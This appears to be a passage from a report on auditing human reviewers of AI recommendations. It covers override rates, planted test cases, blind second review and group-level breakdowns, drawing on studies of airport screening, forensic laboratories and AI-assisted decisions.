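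An entry should record how confident the official was in their first view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Abandoning a guess is usually sensible, but an official who repeatedly abandons firm and correct views has a problem, and the final decisions alone would not reveal it.

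An official in a hurry can type any first view and then copy the recommendation. Recording a first view is most worthwhile for decisions where a person is there to judge independently, such as detention, and for a random sample of routine decisions.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right. Two reviewers see all of them, and each overrides 40.

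| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 10 | 86 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls the two kinds "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides. If *r* is the override rate and *c* the share of overrides that are corrective, then

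accuracy = accuracy of the system alone + r(2c − 1).

With reviewer A, the accuracy of the final decisions is 0.95 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.99. Only 5% of reviewer B's overrides are corrective, so accuracy with B is 0.95 − 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.914, lower than the 0.95 the system would have achieved without B. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, good oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, as well as those from the AI.

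*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Here the override rate is 4% and the error rate is 5%, so both reviewers would look nearly ideal. The paper also holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is a fair suspicion after thousands of cases, but a reviewer whose system is wrong 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

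*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such rates with a review of individual cases. The review is necessary because the table is based on already knowing which 50 recommendations were wrong, which an office has to find out in other ways.

### Planted cases

An organisation can mix test cases with known answers into the normal work. The grants office could invent an application with a budget that does not add up, attach a recommendation to approve it, and see whether the official notices. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) argue that such exercises should become standard practice where people rely on AI advice.

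Airports already use software that projects pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto X-ray images of real baggage and records how many each security officer catches. At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few to retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images and found artificial-looking placement or an implausible scenario in 34% of them. An officer who learns to spot bad editing can score well without becoming better at finding weapons.

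The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, disguised test cases as police submissions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these tests between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who recognised a test and charged a dollar for a wrong guess, so its managers learned which disguises had failed. By 2018 it aimed for tests to make up 5% of its casework. The paper suggests that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

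Keeping the tests secret is worth some effort because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason why announced tests may overstate accuracy. But the Houston analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so the results could not distinguish excellent analysts from adequate ones.

Invented errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on a language model that answers questions from databases. Checks with fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed to catch, and checks that relied on a model's judgement stopped 70% to 90%. The combined score stopped only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but testing them with planted errors presents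 the same difficulty, because somebody has to think of an error before planting it.

The tests must also include sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard measure that takes both kinds of mistake into account:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected),

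where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the sound cases has a d′ of about 1.65. One who rejects half of everything has a d′ of zero.

Any such score is unreliable when it is based on few test cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 cases with errors and 100 without, the standard error in d′ is about 0.25, falling to 0.16 with 400 error-free cases. Few offices could plant that many test cases for each official, so the results are better suited to judging a whole team.

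No real applicant should be harmed by a test. Using invented applicants avoids most of the risk, as long as someone stops the payment. If the office instead attaches a false recommendation to a real application, it has to correct it before the decision takes effect.

### Blind second review

To find mistakes in real decisions, an office can have a second person reassess a sample of cases blind, as the Home Office could do with IPIC. In the Houston laboratory, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes. When the laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases, the two examiners disagreed in eight and settled each disagreement by discussion. The examiners knew the check was blind, so they may have been more careful than usual.

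The sample should include agreements as well as overrides. However, the second reviewer also makes mistakes. Suppose the office samples 96 of each reviewer's 960 agreements in the example above. Reviewer A's sample will contain about one mistake and reviewer B's about five. If the second reviewer is wrong in 5% of cases, that reviewer will disagree with A about six times and with B about nine times, too small a difference to show whether A or B is better. A third person would have to settle the disagreements.

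Reviewing the 40 overrides as well would reveal far more, because the same second reviewer would support about 38 of A's and only about four of B's. The office should mix the overrides and agreements so that the second reviewer cannot tell which is which.

Disagreement with the second reviewer does not prove that the AI misled anyone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked court cases with and without an AI assistant. It counted the cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right, and the cases where a right recommendation kept assisted reviewers from a mistake that unassisted reviewers made. The second kind was more common. An office that counted only the first kind would have concluded that the assistant did harm.

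Two people with the same training may also make the same mistake, and later events do not always show who was right. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. In such cases, blind review measures agreement between professionals, which is useful but not the same as accuracy.

### Breakdowns by reviewer and group

An office should also break its figures down by reviewer, applicant group and direction of override. A total of 40 overrides would not show that 35 of them turned approvals into refusals, or that most of those refusals went to one neighbourhood.

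Small numbers are the main difficulty in comparing override rates between groups. If the true override rate is 4%, a group of 50 applicants will have two overrides on average, but five or more about 5% of the time. An office that compares twenty such groups should therefore expect about one to look suspicious by chance. A suspicious figure is a reason to read the cases before accusing anybody. Comparisons between reviewers also require similar caseloads, which the office can achieve by assigning cases at random.

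Reviewers who know that managers watch their override rate can change it without judging any better. An official whose rate looks too low could raise it by changing a few grants from 60,000 to 59,900. Planted cases and blind review reduce the incentive to do this because they test whether overrides are right.

Publishing each person's override rate could also make decisions worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 online workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator, whose ratings influenced further job offers, saw either only each worker's accuracy or also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see their switching and in 26.2% when the evaluator could, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had been told that only expected accuracy counted, but they feared that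 relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

Publishing individual override rates could push officials to override more often if the audience is more likely to mock them for approving every recommendation, or less often if it is more likely to punish them for an override that turns out badly. Judges, for example, may follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. The office can avoid much of this pressure by publishing the team's rate and giving individual rates only to auditors, together with the results of the blind reviews.
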